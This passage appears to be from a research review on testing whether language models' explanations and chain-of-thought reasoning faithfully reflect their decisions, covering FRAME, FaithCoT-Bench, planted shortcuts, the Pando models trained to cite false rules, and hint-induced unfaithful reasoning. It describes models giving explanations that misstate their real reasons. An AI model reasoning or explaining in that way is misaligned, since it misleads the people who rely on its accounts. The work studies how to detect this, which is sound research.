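Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, built in a known level of association instead of a known reason. They used the predicted label as its own explanation, as if the model explained "have fun" with the words "have fun". No other explanation could be more consistent with the label. They then set out three axioms for a good measure of consistency between explanations and labels:

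- The label used as its own explanation should get the highest score.
- Rewording this explanation should leave its score almost unchanged, while changing its meaning should have a large effect.
- Its score should not depend on how accurate the model is.

Chan and colleagues examined four versions of simulatability on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E. None of the three that used pretrained language models as observers satisfied all three axioms. On e-SNLI, Wiegreffe and colleagues' version gave the label a score of −1.70, so telling the observer the answer did not help. A version close to that of Hase and colleagues gave it 9.10. Chan and colleagues attribute the failures to the observers' pretraining, because an observer that can already work out most answers from the input gains little from an explanation.

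Their own version uses observers without pretraining and gave the label a score of 54.77. It was also more stable, with scores for correct and incorrect predictions differing by 1.85 points, compared with 20.18 for Wiegreffe and colleagues' version and 32.97 for the one resembling Hase and colleagues'. But on CoS-E v1.0 it responded less to changes in meaning, which moved its score by 26.21 points, compared with 83.09 for Wiegreffe and colleagues' version.

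Chan and colleagues also tried this with five people and 50 questions. They shifted every letter by one place, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", to stop the participants from using their knowledge of English. The label's score rose from 51.60 with ordinary text to 71.60 with the coded text.

A measure could satisfy all three axioms without detecting faithfulness, because an explanation that repeats the label doesn't show how the model chose it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work look beyond consistency with the label. The first axiom even favors what Hase and colleagues call leakage, so a score that corrects for leakage could justifiably fail it.

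### Human labels as a substitute for the truth

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to label more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. Four models had written the reasoning in answer to questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. The researchers then scored eleven detection methods against the labels using F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful cases that the method flags.

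Language models acting as judges generally did best. On algebra problems answered by Qwen 2.5 7B, the two judges scored 72.3 and 73.3. The experts marked 26 percent of this reasoning as unfaithful, so flagging every case would score about 41. Of the five perturbation tests, only adding mistakes scored higher than that, at 59.2. The other four scored between 21.3 and 28.6.

However, the labels are expert judgments, not known truth. Shen and colleagues say that a model's internal reasoning is unobservable, and they had the experts look for visible signs such as skipped steps. A language model given the same text may agree with the experts because it detects the same signs. Jacovi and Goldberg rejected human ratings for this reason, and Sun warns that human evaluation of reasoning may be methodologically flawed. The experts agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 81 to 97 on a scale up to 100), but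 only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they could not settle.

The labels also changed between versions. Angdembay and colleagues report that 52 percent of the unfaithful reasoning in the original paper's data came with wrong answers, compared with 69 percent in the later release they used. They also found that the release's documentation had swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers, an error its maintainers have since fixed.

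Angdembay and colleagues used AUC, which is diagnosticity with half credit for ties, calculated over all pairs of faithful and unfaithful examples. A GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.782 overall, 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. On wrong answers, none of the perturbation scores was detectably better than chance, so these scores would not help a user tell whether the explanation for a wrong answer is faithful.

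To avoid relying on annotators for labels, Angdembay and colleagues also used hints that had changed a model's answer from wrong to right but went unmentioned in its reasoning. The step-removal score again tended to rate the unfaithful reasoning as more faithful, with an AUC of 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The comparison is imperfect because the faithful examples came from problems that the models had solved without a hint, where they probably needed each written step less.

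### Planted shortcuts and hidden rules

Experimenters can be more certain of a model's reasons when they train a rule into it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial shortcuts to the training data of text classifiers and checked whether attribution methods ranked the shortcut words highest. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method others had considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) objects that earlier studies of planted shortcuts covered only extreme cases, and uses less extreme ones whose effect on the model is known. These seem a better guide to ordinary models, which may use a cue alongside other evidence.

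In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled the explanations as well as the rules. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some copies also learned to explain the true rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different information.

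Zhong and colleagues used these models to test interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations. Another language model saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any of the tools. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several more elaborate tools gave no reliable benefit. This modestly supports the tests that compare attributions, since gradients carried some information about the decisions.

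The same models would be suitable for evaluating association tests directly. An experimenter could change the information an explanation cites and check whether the decision changes. A good test should pass the copies that learned true explanations and fail those that learned false ones. But this evaluation would show only whether the test can detect a true account of the rule, because the truthful copies learned their explanations from examples the experimenters wrote.

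An experimenter also has to check that the planted rule controls the predictions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* put rules in the prompt, such as one to classify a medical note as urgent if it contained the word "saffron". The smallest model followed such rules 0 percent of the time on one kind of task and 7 percent on the other. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed them 85 to 96 percent of the time overall, but when a rule required two code words, three of these models followed it less than half the time on one kind of task. If a model ignored the "saffron" rule and the experimenter assumed it had followed it, an accurate explanation that left out "saffron" would count as unfaithful. Zhong and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only models that matched the planted rule on more than 95 percent of validation examples.

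The way a behaviour is planted can also affect the conclusions. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to show demographic biases in clinical reasoning. They argue that such models should also keep their general abilities and produce natural reasoning, and they found that some training methods achieved this better than others. A test might detect a bias in a crudely trained model because of side effects that a naturally biased model would not have.

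Angdembay and colleagues produced unfaithful reasoning by telling seven models to justify a given answer, then trained classifiers to distinguish the resulting internal activations from those for genuine solutions. The classifiers succeeded for every model, but for the two models with human-labelled examples, they did not generalize to reasoning that experts had marked unfaithful. Classifiers trained on hint-induced reasoning did generalize for Llama when its answers were wrong, though weakly (an average AUC of 0.616). The human labels are uncertain, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a test that detects constructed cases will detect natural ones.

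For reasoning written before an answer, an experimenter can also compare the effects of editing the text with the effects of directly changing the model's activations. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) made this comparison in small Qwen3 models on a synthetic fact-lookup task. The activation test showed that about three quarters of the written steps affected the answer. The text-editing test overstated causal faithfulness in every condition, most of all on the easiest questions, so the paper recommends treating the test's scores as upper bounds. That advice may not extend to mathematics or code. The two interventions are also not quite equivalent, because the model can respond to an edited sentence as text, whereas changing its activations leaves the text as it was.
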